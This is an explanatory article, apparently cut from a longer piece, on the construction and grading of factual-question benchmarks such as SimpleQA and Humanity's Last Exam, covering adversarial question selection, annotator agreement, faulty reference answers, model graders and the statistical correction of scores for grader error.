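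| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the changed questions and 10 points overall. If the whole gain came from the changed questions, they make up about 26% of the text-only set. The same calculation gives almost exactly the same figure for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. By this estimate, about a quarter of the questions had a fault in the wording or the answer that was worth correcting.

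The changed questions were also easier than the rest for most models. After correction, Grok 4.1 answered 43% of them correctly, compared with 29% of the whole set. This fits the selection effect, since some of these questions probably entered the exam because the models had answered them correctly and the key was wrong. The models had also been confident in many of the answers that were wrong according to the original key. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, the gap between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 after correction.

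One repaired question concerns speculative decoding, where one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The original answer was "less than 1", on the grounds that different chip operations give slightly different numerical results. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, the value the theory predicts. An engineer could defend the original answer, but a model that answered 1 would have been marked wrong, and the question would have counted as a success for its author.

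Using models to help find errors may also move the answer key towards whatever models tend to answer. Human experts made the final decisions, which limits this risk, but some of the 30–40 points could still come from this shift. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, though Qwen3-Max gained no more than its competitors.

### Whose failures count

So far the adversary and the tested model have been similar. Now suppose that models A and B each know half of 1,000 facts, and that whether one knows a fact is independent of whether the other does. If a benchmark keeps only the 500 questions that A misses, A scores 0% and B scores about 50%, although they know the same number of facts. If they knew exactly the same facts, both would score 0%. Real models share much of their training data, so they will fall between these two cases.

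Wei and colleagues looked for this problem by testing four Claude models. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 28.9% of the questions correctly, about nine points less than GPT-4o, so the questions don't only exploit weaknesses peculiar to GPT-4. But this doesn't show that the comparison is fair, because nobody knows how the two models would have done on the discarded drafts. If selection lowered GPT-4o's score more than Claude's, GPT-4o's real lead may have been larger. But part of its measured lead came from guessing more often. GPT-4o left only 1% of the questions unattempted, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet left 35%. Of the questions it did attempt, Claude answered 44.5% correctly, compared with 38.0% for GPT-4o.

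The reading experiment allows a cleaner comparison because Bartolo and colleagues had a separate set of questions for each adversary. They trained fresh copies of BERT and RoBERTa on ordinary questions and all three adversarial sets together, then tested them on held-out questions of each type.

| Test questions | BERT, exact match | RoBERTa, exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.5% | 74.2% |
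| Written against BiDAF | 57.7% | 59.8% |
| Written against BERT | 52.1% | 55.1% |
| Written against RoBERTa | 43.0% | 41.6% |

RoBERTa leads by three points on the questions written against BERT, and BERT leads by about one and a half on those written against RoBERTa. These differences are small, but they remain even after both models trained on thousands of questions of each type. When two models are this close, which one scores higher depends on which model the questions were written against. That choice probably wouldn't change the ranking of models 20 points apart.

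People can also be the point of comparison. A benchmark on which models do badly could be hard for everyone, or it could expose a weakness that people don't have. AdvScore, the measure that Sung and colleagues used to award their prizes, is meant to separate these cases. They use item response theory to estimate a person's or model's chance of answering question *j* correctly:

*P* = *σ*(*γ_j* × (*β* − *θ_j*))

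Here *β* is skill, *θ_j* is the question's difficulty, and *γ_j* is how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with skill. *σ* turns any number into a probability, and gives 50% when skill equals difficulty. The human advantage *μ_j* in the AdvScore formula compares people of above-average skill among people with models of above-average skill among models.

This is more informative than counting correct answers. "What is a capital of Georgia?" and "Who founded Tbilisi?" might have the same success rate, the first because it has two defensible answers (Atlanta and Tbilisi) and the second because it is hard. But knowing more helps only with the second, so their estimates of *γ_j* will differ.

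Sung and colleagues calculated the score for four sets, using 9,347 human responses and ten models.

| Set | Content | Average human advantage (*μ*) | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | Their own trivia questions | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | Quiz questions by Wallace and colleagues | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | Claims to fact-check | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | Two-step general knowledge | −0.12 | −0.21 |

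All four sets were meant to be hard for models, but models now do better than people on two of them. AdvQA's first place is less surprising given that Sung and colleagues paid its question writers according to this measure. Part of the difference in *μ* may also come from the people who answered, since AdvQA's included teams at a live quiz competition, while Bamboogle's were crowdworkers.

### Annotators repeat what works

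SimpleQA contains 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, such as Motavita (1816) and Turbo (1840). An annotator who had discovered that GPT-4 gets such dates wrong could produce another accepted question by substituting a different town. Haas and colleagues suspect that many of the near-duplicates come from single annotators, but OpenAI did not release data that would confirm this. They also found eight questions about the codes of Indian vehicle registration offices and seven about which *South Park* episode something happens in.

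The 119 questions are only 2.7% of the benchmark, but that is enough to affect the order of closely ranked models. GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 were half a point apart on SimpleQA, so if one of them had learned a table of Colombian founding dates, that alone could have decided their order. Repetition also makes the benchmark less precise than its size suggests, because 119 similar questions provide much less independent evidence about a model than 119 different ones.

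Haas and colleagues tracked Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score as they reduced SimpleQA to 1,000 questions. The F-score averages the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly, giving more weight to the lower share.

| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro, F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Allow each source page only once | 3,095 | 54.3 |
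| Remove questions with similar meanings | 2,871 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions with similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Respect publishers' restrictions on AI use | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance answer types and topics | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Remove questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove questions that leading models all answer | 1,000 | 55.6 |

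To find questions with similar meanings, the researchers used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that related texts get similar lists. They treated two questions as duplicates if the similarity of their lists exceeded 0.77, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. To find questions with similar wording, they used a measure that gives shared rare words more weight than shared common ones, and reviewed every pair above 0.4 by hand. They kept the question about when Tipacoque became a municipality and removed the ones about Motavita and Turbo.

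The balancing step reduced the overrepresented types. Dates were the answer to 33% of SimpleQA's questions and, according to Epoch AI, to 22% of the final set. The share of places rose from 10% to 15%. In the largest single cut after the first step, Haas and colleagues removed 809 questions because the websites that supported them restrict AI companies' use of their content.

Haas and colleagues selected for difficulty again. When they chose among near-duplicates or questions with the same source, and when they balanced the set, they preferred questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. The formula for faulty questions implies that this should have concentrated the remaining errors, and there is some sign that it did. Of the 1,218 questions left after balancing, they removed 145, or 12%, because of ambiguity or conflicting sources. That is about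 four times the error rate that Wei and colleagues had estimated for the whole benchmark. Haas and colleagues may have been stricter, but preferring questions that three good models fail on would also raise the rate.

The final step shows how much selection can lower a score. After the cleaning, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58.4. The researchers then removed 73 questions that all the selecting models had answered correctly, with the stated aim of leaving developers room for improvement, and the score fell to 55.6. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered all 73 correctly, removing them would have lowered its accuracy by about three points, close to the actual drop of 2.8. Because cleaning had made the benchmark easier, this selection brought the average score across models back to nearly what it was on the original SimpleQA.

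The average doesn't show some shifts between models. Relative to the original, GPT-4o lost 3.5 points, Claude Opus 4 lost 4.0 and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 4.4, and all three losses were statistically significant. GPT-4o had been one of the models used to select questions, and the two Claude models are successors of another. The smaller OpenAI model o4-mini gained 2.9 points. As a result, DeepSeek R1 overtook Claude Opus 4, and o4-mini overtook Claude Sonnet 4, while the other models kept their places.

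We would expect this pattern if selection penalises the adversaries and related models, but it isn't conclusive. An earlier Gemini model was also used in the selection, yet Gemini 2.5 Flash lost only 1.4 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained half a point. The mix of topics and answer types changed at the same time, which could have hurt some models more than others.

### How selected sets age

A question set written to defeat a weak model can soon become easy. BiDAF failed every question that annotators wrote against it, but RoBERTa, trained on all the sets together, got 59.8% of them exactly right, compared with 62.6% for an individual non-expert, according to Bartolo and colleagues. Sung and colleagues found that TrickMe was the most adversarial of four sets when they included only models available in 2020, but its adversarial score fell sharply over the next four years. Bamboogle and FM2 have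 had negative scores since 2022. Bamboogle's questions all combine two simple facts, such as which US state is the second largest by area and what its capital is, so they lost most of their difficulty once models could do this reliably.

Scores on SimpleQA have risen more slowly. The best F-score at its launch was o1-preview's 44.8. In September 2025, Haas and colleagues reported 55.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same questions and 55.6 on their own version, SimpleQA Verified. GPT-5 scored 50.5 and 52.3. The grading seems to have stayed consistent, since GPT-4o scored 38.4 on SimpleQA both times. These figures are more than a year old, so they are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. They are also hard to compare with newer results, because in August 2026 Epoch AI retired all the SimpleQA Verified scores it had measured without its new instruction to guess.

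As models improve, faulty questions account for a growing share of their apparent mistakes, even if no more questions are selected for model failure. If 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are wrong, they account for about 7% of the replies by Gemini 2.5 Pro that did not earn credit. They would account for 38% for a model that misses only 5% of the sound questions. At that 3% error rate, a perfect model would be expected to score about 97, which is roughly what DeepSeek reached with search (97.1).

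*Humanity's Last Exam* probably has a much lower limit. The gains after correction suggest that 26% of its original text-only questions are faulty. If so, a model that answered all the others correctly and matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the faulty ones would score about 79%.

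## Writing a question that has one indisputable answer

A question is faulty if its reference answer is wrong, but also if another answer is just as right. The grader knows only the stored answer, so it will mark a model wrong for giving the other one. To prevent this, Wei and colleagues required every SimpleQA question to have a single, indisputable answer, and gave their annotators four rules:

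- The question must state what kind of answer it wants.
- The answer must not change over time.
- A web page must support the answer, and the annotator must link to it.
- It must have been possible to answer the question by 31 December 2023.

The first rule is that a question must specify the scope of its answer. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" has at least two correct answers, Chicago and the law firm Sidley & Austin, so annotators had to ask "which city" or "which company". They also had to replace "when" with "what year" or "what date".

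The second rule excludes many ordinary questions. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, trained a classifier to recognise questions whose answers can change. It labelled 18% of Natural Questions and 6% of TriviaQA as changeable. These figures may be a little high, because in tests the classifier mistook stable questions for changeable ones twice as often as the reverse. One question in Natural Questions is which city will host the next Winter Olympics, and the reference answer is Beijing. By 2025 the right answer was Milan, which is also out of date because those Games took place in February 2026.

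When a question's answer could change over time, annotators could often add a detail that fixed the answer. The answer to "Who is Meredith's partner in *Grey's Anatomy*?" may change with each new season, so the annotator would add "in Season 13". Wei and colleagues thought that adding "as of 2023" would make the questions contrived, so they did not allow it.

The cutoff date instead keeps models with more recent training data from having an advantage on questions about recent events.

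### A repair, step by step

Suppose an annotator wants to ask about the award Michio Sugeno received. The first three drafts below are made up, and the last is the actual SimpleQA question.

| Draft | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| Who won the Rosenblatt Award? | It has a different winner in different years, and the name is incomplete |
| Who is the latest recipient of the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award? | The answer changes with the next award |
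| Who is the latest recipient of the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award as of 2023? | The answer is fixed, but the rules exclude "as of 2023" |
| Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010? | Nothing, provided that only one person received it that year |

The condition in the last row is easy to overlook. If two people had shared the award in 2010, the question would have looked just as precise, and a page about either would have supported an answer. The annotator must check the full list of recipients to rule this out.

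### Checking the wording and the answer

Wei and colleagues first used ChatGPT, with instructions and a few worked examples, to check the drafts for missing units, answers that change over time and questions with several answers. Annotators had to revise any question it flagged. ChatGPT then corrected the grammar and punctuation, under instructions not to change the content.

Next, the second annotator researched the question without seeing the first one's answer, and judged whether the question had a single, indisputable answer and whether that answer would stay the same. The second annotator worked from the edited wording, so a correction that accidentally changed the question's meaning could also cause the two annotators to disagree.

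The researchers kept a question only if it met all of these conditions:

1. ChatGPT judged that the two annotators' answers agreed.
2. The second annotator answered yes to both questions.
3. The annotators' links led to at least two different web domains.

The first annotator supplied one link and the second supplied one to three, so the third condition applied to between two and four links. Wei and colleagues don't report how many questions failed each condition. Those counts would have been useful, since frequent disagreement would suggest that the annotators often made mistakes or that many drafts were unclear.

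### The third annotator's 56 failures

Wei and colleagues based their error estimate on the random sample of 1,000 questions that they gave to a third annotator. The grader marked 94.4% of this annotator's answers correct, and the researchers then examined the other 56 by hand.

| Why the grader did not accept the answer | Questions |
|---|---|
| The answer was correct, and the grader made a mistake | 15 |
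| The answer was incomplete, such as a year where the question asked for month and year | 7 |
| The annotator's answer contradicted the annotator's own source | 6 |
| The question or its reference answer had a real problem | 28 |

Only the last row, with 28 of the 56 apparent failures, counts against the benchmark. The 28 in the first three rows were mistakes by the grader or the third annotator. OpenAI therefore estimated the benchmark's error rate at about 3%. With a sample of 1,000, sampling error alone means the true rate could be roughly 2% to 4%.

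The estimate also assumes that the grader never accepted an answer it should have rejected. A more serious limitation is that the researchers examined only answers the grader had rejected, so they did not count a faulty question if the third annotator happened to give the reference answer.

### Cases that the rules don't settle

Wei and colleagues give an example of each of the most common problems among the 28 questions. The examples need different fixes, even though they look similar in a list of errors.

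One question was about the distance between two cities but didn't specify driving or flying distance. Specifying one removes most of the ambiguity, but "driving distance" still depends on the route and on where in each city the journey starts and ends. Questions about measurements like this need both precise wording and an answer key that gives an acceptable range.

Another question was when Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve. History.com and Wikipedia give different dates. Nixon presumably retired on one particular day, so the question has a single true answer, but the conflicting sources leave that answer open to dispute. More precise wording wouldn't help. The annotator could add "according to Wikipedia", but then the question would be about what a web page says. Otherwise somebody has to find a better source, such as a service record, or discard the question.

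The last example concerns John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, which the Pacific National Exhibition showed in both 2014 and 2015. The mistake is assuming that it was shown in only one year, which is easy to miss because the sources don't conflict and the wording seems clear. An annotator who finds a page about the 2014 exhibition has followed the rule about evidence and has no obvious reason to keep looking, even though a page that confirms one answer rarely rules out others.

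Comparing annotators' answers is also a weak test for this kind of fault. Suppose a question has two correct answers, and each annotator has an 80% chance of giving the better-known one and otherwise gives the other. The first two annotators will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), so the question will probably pass. If it does, the third annotator has only a 24% chance of giving a different answer. About three-quarters of such questions in the sample would therefore not have counted towards the 2.8%. The yes-or-no question about whether there was a single answer was a further safeguard, but it only helped if the second annotator knew of or suspected another answer.

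### Does agreement show that an answer is right?

The argument for using two annotators is that they are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance. Suppose each gets 10% of questions wrong, and each wrong answer is equally likely to be any of five. They will then give the same wrong answer to 0.2% of questions, and both will answer correctly 81% of the time. When they agree, they will be wrong about one time in 400.

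This calculation assumes that the annotators' mistakes are independent. But two people who type the same question into a search engine will often open the same page, and Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. If the page is wrong, two careful annotators will copy the same error and agree.

The right-hand column of the table adds this possibility. Its figures are based on the assumptions that the annotators all use the same page for 80% of questions and that 3% of those pages give a wrong answer.

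| Annotators who must agree | Wrong answers among agreements, independent mistakes | Wrong answers among agreements, shared pages |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.25% | 2.6% |
| Three | 0.005% | 2.4% |

A third annotator removes nearly all independent mistakes but hardly any shared ones. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that a method treating reviewers' judgements as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label if the reviewers share a persistent bias.

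Some statements in Wikipedia contradict each other. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, took 700 random facts from English Wikipedia and used a language model with search to look for contradictions elsewhere in the encyclopedia. The model flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed that 23 of them, or 3.3% of the sample, contradicted another statement. Using the same method, they found contradictions for 4.0% of the examples in AmbigQA, a set of questions designed to have unique answers within Wikipedia.

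The French nobleman François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the duchy of Châtellerault in 1515, but a Wikipedia table dates the title to 1492, the year he was born. Two annotators who both relied on that table would agree on the wrong year.

Semnani and colleagues also assembled a larger collection of 331 inconsistent facts. More than half involved numbers, and 42% of those were off by one, often in a date or year. This is a concern for SimpleQA, where a third of the answers are dates. The share of facts that are wrong could be lower than the 3.3% figure, because when two statements contradict each other, one of them may be right. It could also be higher, because the search may have missed some contradictions and can't detect a mistake that Wikipedia repeats consistently or makes only once.

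The rule about two domains should catch some of these errors, since an independent site may give the correct date. But the rule only requires different domains, and a second site may have taken its date from Wikipedia. Using several domains doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. In 2025 and 2026, the startup Oumi used SimpleQA to test the AI-written summaries that Google shows with its search results. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, one summary said the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987 instead of 1986. Its sources, a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page, contained conflicting information. An annotator who linked to the same three pages would have satisfied the rule.

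Annotators can also agree because they read an ambiguous question the same way. If both take "distance" to mean driving distance, they will give the same number and may never notice the ambiguity. *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally* (2022) similarly warns that annotators can agree with one another while all misreading what the guidelines' author intended.

Agreement shows that several people can find the same answer with the pages available to them. This rules out many careless errors, and a benchmark needs it for its scores to be reproducible, but it doesn't establish that the answer is true. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) likewise notes that when people judge replies against a supplied reference, their agreement does not by itself establish that their labels measure factual correctness.

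Reviewers for later benchmarks look for flawed questions more directly. For their search questions, Cheng and colleagues had three people check whether the stored answer was correct, whether any other answer could also be correct, and whether the answer was likely to change in the next five years. They kept only questions that passed all three checks with all three people. The second check is meant to catch cases like Lennon's car. For the recall questions, reviewers had to reject an answer if they found the topic disputed, even if some sources supported the answer, so they would probably have rejected Nixon's retirement date.

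But these reviewers could see the proposed answer, whereas SimpleQA's second annotator had to find one independently. Yang and colleagues give a reason to prefer independent answers. They show that under some conditions, asking for a new label can distinguish a correct label from a wrong one supported by a shared bias, while further reviews of the existing label can't. Seeing the proposed answer may also bias reviewers by suggesting what to search for. A new answer from the same faulty page is no better, though, so ideally the second annotator would use different sources and not see the first answer.

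### How SimpleQA Verified reconciled its sources

While cleaning SimpleQA, Haas and colleagues cut it to 1,218 questions and then compared its sources. They looked at the pages the annotators had linked to and at answers from several models with search, treating numerical answers separately.

They removed 101 questions with non-numerical answers because the questions were clearly ambiguous or their sources supported more than one distinct answer. They corrected the answer or the links where they could. For numerical answers, a model that could run code checked whether the values in the sources were within 5% of SimpleQA's answer. They removed another 44 questions that failed this check, for a total of 145, or 12%.

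In a final manual review, the researchers found smaller faults. Some questions asked for a month and year but had a full date as the reference answer, or the reverse. Some links no longer worked or were irrelevant, including one to an NFT, a kind of digital collectible. The researchers corrected these faults where possible.

Part of the gap between this 12% and the estimated error rate of 3% comes from the earlier selection for difficulty, which concentrates faulty questions. An error rate of 2.8% means about 121 faulty questions in the original 4,326. The step that enforced publishers' restrictions removed 30% of the questions then remaining, regardless of difficulty. If it removed the same share of the faulty questions, and no other step removed any, about 84 would be left, or 7% of the 1,218 questions. Even with an original error rate of 4%, the upper end of the margin, the figure would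 be only 10%. Selection for difficulty could therefore account for much of the difference, but probably not all of it.

The rest could be faults that the third annotator's answers did not reveal, such as second correct answers and errors on shared pages. But Haas and colleagues also applied a different test by removing questions whose sources conflicted, and a reference answer can be right even if some website contradicts it.

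Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores suggest that this happened fairly often. Its F-score was 54.0 before the 145 questions were removed and 56.5 afterwards. The model attempted nearly every question, so these scores are close to its accuracy and imply about 658 correct answers before the removal and 606 after. It had therefore given the reference answer to about 52 of the removed questions, or 36%. This is probably an underestimate, because corrections to the remaining questions would also have raised the later score. If all 145 reference answers had been wrong, the model should have matched very few of them, except where it had learned the same mistake from the same pages.

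Removing these questions was still reasonable, since a benchmark doesn't need questions whose answers people can dispute. But the 12% combines wrong answers with answers that nobody could confirm. Zhai and colleagues separated the two in their revision of *Humanity's Last Exam*. They left the unresolved items in the data, labelled them as uncertain, and described where the uncertainty came from.

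In April 2026, after Oumi reported its results on SimpleQA, Google publicly objected that the benchmark contained wrong answers and said it preferred SimpleQA Verified. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, replied for Oumi that Gemini models score within about 3% of each other on the two sets. This is a weak defence of the original answers, because cleaning the set and selecting harder questions had largely opposite effects on scores. Oumi found the reference answer in 91% of the summaries it assessed with Gemini 3, so if 3% of the reference answers are faulty, they could account for up to a third of the apparent mistakes.

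## How a model grades short answers, and how often it errs

The simplest way to grade a short answer is exact matching, in which a program checks whether the answer is identical to the reference answer. If the reference answer is "New York", the program rejects "New York City", along with every reply that puts the answer in a sentence. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared exact matching with people's verdicts on 141 answers from two models. Exact matching rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers, or 42%, but accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. It therefore understates accuracy, probably by more for a model that writes full sentences than for one that gives only a name.

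The word-overlap score that Bartolo and colleagues used, with its 40% threshold, accepts "New York City". But it rejects "The 2010 IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award went to Michio Sugeno", which scores 33% because only two of its ten words are in the reference answer. It also accepts "October 24, 2018" when the reference answer is "October 23, 2018", with a score of 67%. A program can instead check whether the reference answer appears anywhere in the reply, though this would accept "It wasn't Michio Sugeno". In the test by Feng and colleagues, this check reduced the number of correct answers rejected from 48 to 19 but accepted two wrong ones.

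A language model can, in principle, handle all of these cases. *SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2025) compared three grading methods with the majority verdict of three people, using replies from three models to two sets of questions. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.48 to 0.60 for exact matching, from 0.55 to 0.76 for word overlap with a 50% threshold, and from 0.70 to 0.90 for GPT-4 with the reference answer. GPT-4 did best in all six combinations of model and question set.

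The reference answer matters a great deal. On one of these sets of replies, GPT-4 scored 0.77 with the reference answer, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 0.38 without it. Graders without a reference answer tended to accept wrong replies.

Some researchers combine exact matching with model grading. For search questions, *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) checks for an exact match first and calls a model only if there isn't one. This saves money at little risk, because an answer identical to the reference answer is rarely wrong.

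### The three grades

SimpleQA's grader is a version of ChatGPT. It receives the question, the reference answer and the reply, along with about 960 words of instructions, and returns a single letter for one of three grades. Wei and colleagues define them as follows:

- Correct: the reply fully contains the reference answer and does not contradict it.
- Incorrect: the reply contradicts the reference answer in any way, even if it hedges.
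- Not attempted: the reply does not fully give the reference answer, but does not contradict it either.

These definitions don't make clear how to grade many replies, so the instructions also contain fourteen sample replies to a question about the names of Barack Obama's children. "Malia and Sasha" is graded correct, even if the model adds that it isn't sure or gives the daughters' birth dates. Adding a third child called Susan makes the reply incorrect. "Malia" alone is also incorrect, but if the model adds that it doesn't know the other name, the reply is graded "not attempted".

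Other rules allow some omissions and misspellings. A model can answer "San Francisco" when the reference answer is "San Francisco, California", or misspell a name that is still clearly recognisable. If the reference answer contains more than the question asks for, such as both the number and the title of a television episode, either one is enough.

The table applies these instructions to five made-up replies to a real SimpleQA question, which asks for the day, month and year when Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* was certified gold. The reference answer is October 23, 2018.

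| Reply | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "23 October 2018, but I'd double-check that" | Correct | The full date is there, and the model may express doubt |
| "October 23, 2018. It was her sixth gold album." | Correct | The reference answer has nothing on her other albums, so there is no contradiction |
| "Either October 23 or October 24, 2018" | Incorrect | One of the two dates contradicts the reference answer |
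| "I know it went gold, but I don't know when" | Not attempted | There is no date and no contradiction |
| "October 2018" | Unclear | See below |

The second reply would count as correct even if the album was really her fifth to go gold, because the grader has no stored answer to check that claim against.

The last reply is incomplete but doesn't contradict anything, so under the definition it counts as "not attempted". Yet the sample reply "Malia" is also incomplete, and the instructions list it as incorrect. In practice, the grader seems to follow the sample. When the third annotator in SimpleQA's audit gave only a year for a question that asked for a month and year, the grader marked the answer incorrect. *AraDynFact* (2026), an Arabic benchmark with the same three grades, explicitly counts partial answers as incorrect, so the same grade can have a slightly different meaning in different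 benchmarks.

### Two errors in 300, or 15 in 56

Wei and colleagues did not formally study their grader's accuracy, but they read 300 replies by hand, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with two of the grades. In the audit of 1,000 questions, 15 of the 56 answers that the grader marked incorrect were right. These error rates, below 1% and 27%, are compatible because the replies came from very different sources.

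The annotator in the audit was right far more often than the models. The grader accepted 944 of the annotator's answers and wrongly rejected 15. If all 944 were right, the annotator gave 959 right answers, and the grader wrongly rejected 1.6% of them. The 15 make up a large share of the rejections only because the grader rejected just 41 other answers.

Suppose the grader makes the same mistake equally often on replies from GPT-4o, which answered 38% of the questions correctly. Out of 1,000 replies, about 380 would be right, and the grader would reject six of them. The rejected replies would also include about 620 that deserved no credit, so a person reading 100 rejected replies would expect to find about one mistake. This is consistent with what Wei and colleagues found.

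The grader's mistakes, like faulty questions, matter more as models improve. For a model that answers 97% of the questions correctly, the same 1.6% would account for about a third of its apparent errors. The hand-read sample is also too small to show that the grader is almost perfect, because a true error rate of 2% could still produce only two disagreements in 300 replies.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) more carefully checked a variant of SimpleQA's instructions, using an open-weight Qwen model as the grader and questions from two older sets. A random sample of 240 replies was labelled without knowledge of the grader's verdicts. The grader agreed with 97.1% of these labels, while a program that matched strings and looked for phrases of refusal agreed with 83.8%. Moon also labelled 60 replies on which the two methods had disagreed. The model was right on 86.7% of them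 and the program on 10%. Replacing the model with the program would have changed the outcome of two of Moon's hypothesis tests.

People don't always agree when they grade short answers either. In *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), two people independently graded a random sample of 100 replies in a memory benchmark. They agreed on 92.7% of the replies for which both gave a definite verdict. The automated grader agreed with one of them 92.9% of the time and with the other 90.6%, so by this standard it was about as reliable as a second person.

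### Numbers and the revised instructions

SimpleQA's grader also had trouble with numbers because its instructions conflict. The general rule requires a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer, but one example accepts "1.75" for a man's height of 1.73 metres. The example is meant to show that a reply can leave out the unit, and whoever wrote it apparently overlooked the number.

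Following the rule strictly leads to odd results. The reference answer for the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 is 2,111,578. The grader marked a model's answer of 2,111,532 incorrect for being off by 0.002%, but the height that the instructions accept is off by more than 1%.

Haas and colleagues looked for such problems systematically when they made SimpleQA Verified. They collected replies from several models and had the grader mark each one ten times at a temperature of 2.0. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and 2.0 is very high. They then read the replies with the most inconsistent grades.

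Grading the same reply several times can reveal inconsistency that a single grading can't. If the grader accepts a reply nine times out of ten, a single grading will probably mark it correct, but ten gradings have a 65% chance of including at least one rejection. Repetition can't find mistakes that the grader makes every time, though. Feng and colleagues make the same point about averaging several runs, which reduces random variation but leaves systematic error unchanged.

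Haas and colleagues found four recurring patterns. Two concerned whether a reply was correct:

- The model gave the right answer but added information or corrected the question. Asked who governed Assam from February to May 1949, one model named the right man and added that he had stayed in office until 1950.
- The model gave an approximate number. The reference answer for how many stars Annie Jump Cannon could classify in an hour is 200, and a model calculated 180 from a rate of three per minute.

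The other two concerned whether the model had attempted an answer at all:

- The model claimed that the information didn't exist or was hard to find, for example because it could find no Colombian footballer of the name in the question.
- The model avoided the question, for example by replying that a television series never states exactly how long a character worked in his department.

The researchers then rewrote the instructions. Under the new rules, the grader judges only the direct answer and ignores anything else that doesn't contradict the reference answer. A reply may mention several candidates if it eventually gives one as its final answer, and the grader judges that one. If it never does, the grader marks the reply "not attempted", so "Either October 23 or October 24, 2018" would no longer be marked incorrect. The new instructions also include more examples of evasive replies.

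For numbers, Haas and colleagues dropped the rule about significant figures and wrote an acceptable range into each reference answer.

| Kind of number | Margin | Share of numerical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Counts up to 50 and other exact quantities | None | 44% |
| Most quantities from 51 to 10,000 | About 1% | 42% |
| Most quantities above 10,000 | About 5% | 6% |
| Codes, identifiers and data errors | Excluded | 8% |

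This step alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5 to 58.4, or about 20 replies. The model hadn't changed, yet the gain was larger than the gap between GPT-5 and o3 on the finished benchmark.

The ranges make the grading more consistent, but not always more sensible. The answer about Edinburgh Castle now counts as correct, but so would one that is off by 100,000 visitors, although the question asks for the exact number. And if Cannon's 200 stars fall under the 1% rule, the estimate of 180 is now clearly incorrect, even though 200 itself looks rounded.

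### Correcting a score for known errors

If researchers know how often a grader errs, they can correct the scores it produces. They need two rates. Sensitivity is the share of truly correct replies that the grader accepts, and specificity is the share of all other replies that it rejects. For this purpose, a reply marked not attempted counts as rejected. The observed score is then

observed = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

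The first term is the correct replies that the grader accepts, and the second is the wrong ones that it accepts by mistake. Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader with 98% sensitivity and 97% specificity gives a model an observed score of 40%. The true rate is 0.37 / 0.95, or about 39%. The score is slightly too high because the model gives more wrong replies than right ones, so the grader has more chances to accept a wrong reply than to reject a right one.

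If a model were right 60% of the time, these two kinds of error would cancel out with this grader. Above that rate, the observed score is too low, so a model that is right 95% of the time would score about 93%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend correcting the score with a method that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test.

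*Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports figures for a real model grader. People and the model both graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions against official answers.

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Grader: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The grader agreed with people on 88.3% of the answers. When it erred, it nearly always rejected a correct answer, often because the answer was not very specific. It accepted 85% of correct answers (its sensitivity) and rejected 97% of incorrect ones (its specificity), so it gave GPT-4o a score of 62% when people would have given it 72%. If it made errors at the same rates on another model with an observed score of 50%, that model's true score would be about 57%.

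Researchers have to estimate both rates from replies that people have graded, which adds uncertainty. If they used 100 correct and 100 incorrect replies in the example with the 40% score, this uncertainty alone would put a margin of two to three points on either side of the corrected 39%. The correction is only one point, so it would hardly be worth making without a larger sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the result becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity sum to only slightly more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

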